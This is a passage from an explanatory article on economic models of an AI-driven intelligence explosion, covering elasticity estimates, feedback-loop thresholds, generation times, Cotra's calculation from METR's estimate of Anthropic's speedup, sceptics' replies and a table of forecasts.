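- If σ is above 1, the condition is the same as in the standard model: λ must be larger than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of the research must be larger than β.
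- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve.

In the earlier example with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, each doubling took 0.93 times as long as the last. If σ is 1 and labour's share is one half, λ times that share is 0.25, and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last. If σ is below 1, an explosion is unlikely. With a negative β, human researchers alone could cause an explosion even if their number didn't grow, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

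They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies greatly increased the computing power they used per employee. This suggests that they could easily use computing power in place of labour, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

In the second model, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the best models instead of measuring raw computing power. Suppose a company gets 100 times as much computing power for research, but its best model also takes 100 times as much to train. The company can still run only the same number of full-size experiments. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet the companies spent a larger share of their money on them. That suggests they could not easily use labour instead,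 and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The models produce opposite results because they define the scarce resource differently. Which is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which cannot be determined from the data. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The second estimate is especially fragile because, under its definition, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

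### A condition that companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing between such models by asking how much total research effort increases when AI gets better, whatever the bottlenecks. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. Judging by past models, doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure of capability used here. If the returns to research are 1, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort to keep the loop going, or add about 15% more effort per point.

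Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this condition, Anthropic's feedback loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made the company's research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave no speedup when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and a fourfold speedup by the time of Opus 4.8, the figure from Anthropic's staff survey. This works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a speedup of about 11-fold over the same 16 points.

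The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true response even further below the threshold. But the response seems to be growing, so an average since early 2025 may be lower than the current response. The 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in October does not show that the company has passed the threshold, because it came with stronger models and refers to labour, not total research effort. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR, call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

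Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress could speed up for a while, but even if that part came to need no computing power, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. Some code also has little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

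Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs (2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (1.5-fold). If new algorithms help mainly at larger scales, an AI that kept inventing them would gain less and less without more training compute. But researchers may have found such algorithms only because companies kept increasing the scale, and they could look for other kinds if companies could no longer get more chips.

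Money could also strengthen the loop. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models. Progress could then keep accelerating even if better software alone were not enough. This route is slower, because companies have to earn or raise the money and manufacturers have to build the chips.

### How long each turn of the loop takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately speeding up the search for the next. In practice, a company has to finish a better AI system before using it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one turn of the loop the "generation time" and shows that it changes the models' predictions.

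A vertical asymptote is a date by which the equations make AI capability pass every finite level. The loop must complete infinitely many generations before that date, so the time each generation takes must shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. The gains from those generations must also add up without limit, although each one can be small.

In a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit within four years. But if each round of improvement takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so speed can't become infinite in that time, however large each gain is.

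Progress can keep accelerating without an asymptote. Suppose every generation takes six months, and the first four multiply capability by 2, 3, 4 and 5. After two years, capability has increased 120-fold and is still accelerating, but it will never become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that this kind of growth is much more likely than the continuous models suggest.

AlphaZero's method had a very short generation time. During AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, a batch of 25,000 games took about 22 minutes on average, and the network learned continuously from new games. But progress levelled off as the network approached the limits of its size and training. Getting better at Go also did not shorten the generation time much, because a stronger network of the same size takes just as long to evaluate a position.

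Language models have the opposite problem. If training a new model takes three months, even AI researchers that needed no time to think could produce only four generations a year. Eth and Davidson answer in the Forethought report that a company could use software improvements to shorten training. Algorithms that are twice as efficient train the same model in half the time. But each generation probably takes some minimum time that no improvement can remove. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research would impose such a minimum, allowing at most 26 generations a year.

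Some loops are much faster than training. Rewriting an agent's harness can take seconds, while developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if the slower ones made no progress, because each fast loop changes only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

It therefore describes an explosion in phases. Progress speeds up as AI replaces slow human steps, settles at a fast but steady percentage rate once the generation time can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. The middle phases could still be dangerous. Even if AI made research only ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does at the current pace.

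Earlier measurements could not show whether an asymptote was coming, because that depends on how the generation time changes later. Some measures can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. An AI system that gets 99% of tasks right makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks. If it later gets every task right, the number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, but the system may be no better at inventing new ideas.

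### Cotra's calculation from METR's estimate

Cotra worked backwards from the finding by METR that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, to see how much AI must be speeding up its researchers:

1. **Algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast.** Effective compute grows through better algorithms and more training compute, and training compute has not sped up. If each used to contribute 5 points of progress a year, doubling the total from 10 to 20 requires 15 from algorithms, three times as many as before. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of the total, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three because the speedup, and AI's share of it, are uncertain.
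2. **Labour must have increased four- to ninefold.** With labour and computing power for experiments weighted equally, algorithms improve with the square root of labour. The increase in labour is therefore the square of two to three, assuming that computing power for experiments has not sped up either.
3. **By now, the increase must be perhaps tenfold.** After months of faster progress, researchers have found more of the easy improvements, so keeping up the doubled pace takes more labour than reaching it did.

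Cotra compares a tenfold increase to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. That is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in each other's way.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast. With equal weights, labour must have increased about sixfold, before the adjustment for harder ideas. If labour accounts for two-thirds of research instead, it must have increased about fourfold, and if one-third, about 16-fold. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, as in the top row of the earlier table, no increase in labour could have made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast.

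Cotra expects the speedup from AI to grow as the models improve, which could make the acceleration compound. But according to the third step, the speedup has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old pace, and it would have to grow even faster for progress to accelerate further. METR's single estimate cannot show whether the speedup will grow that fast.

### Replies from sceptics and from Epoch AI

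Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions Cotra's starting point. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them. He argues that extra computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, probably caused part of the acceleration. If so, Cotra's calculation attributes too much of the acceleration to labour, because it assumes that experiments did not speed up.

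He also argues that the findings provide little evidence about superintelligence. An AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields. Law firms, hospitals and factories would have to supply much of that data, and faster AI research might not lead them to supply it any sooner. METR's report does not address the step from AI research to other fields, so people who thought it would be slow have no reason to change their minds.

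Tadepalli does accept that the findings bear on the automation of AI research. Davidson also sees them as some evidence for an explosion, so the two disagree mainly about what happens after AI research is automated.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on the Stockfish estimate, and Parker Whitfill have argued that the debate needs experiments. Statistics on past progress cannot settle it, because researchers have only poor measures of both effort and results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would show directly how well one can replace the other. Companies could run a cheaper version by varying the amount of AI labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

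### Forecasts

Most recent forecasts are about when AI will automate AI research or match human experts, not about whether progress will then keep speeding itself up. Cunningham and colleagues report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 that AI would probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz reports an even earlier date from the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's findings to update its own forecast, which Tadepalli disputes.

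| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, surveyed by METR | August 2025 | 8% chance that effective compute will be growing three times as fast by 2029 |
| Experts in the same survey | August 2025 | 20% chance of the same |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | 60% chance of an AI that could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028 |
| Benjamin Todd | November 2026 | Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027 |
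| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35–65% chance of AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 |
| Karthik Tadepalli | November 2026 | Superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely |

The 2025 survey may already be too cautious. A little over a year later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold, although that figure covers one company and uses a different measure. Todd's forecast, by contrast, may be too fast. The tasks that Claude does not yet lead may be the hardest to automate, in which case the trend would slow before it reached 100%.

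The AI Futures Project and Tadepalli differ mostly about the last step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at nearly everything. In the project's model, this step is one more stage of AI research, so faster research brings it closer. Tadepalli suspects that it requires data from the outside world that AI lacks. If so, AI could speed up its own development for some time without becoming much better at most other work.
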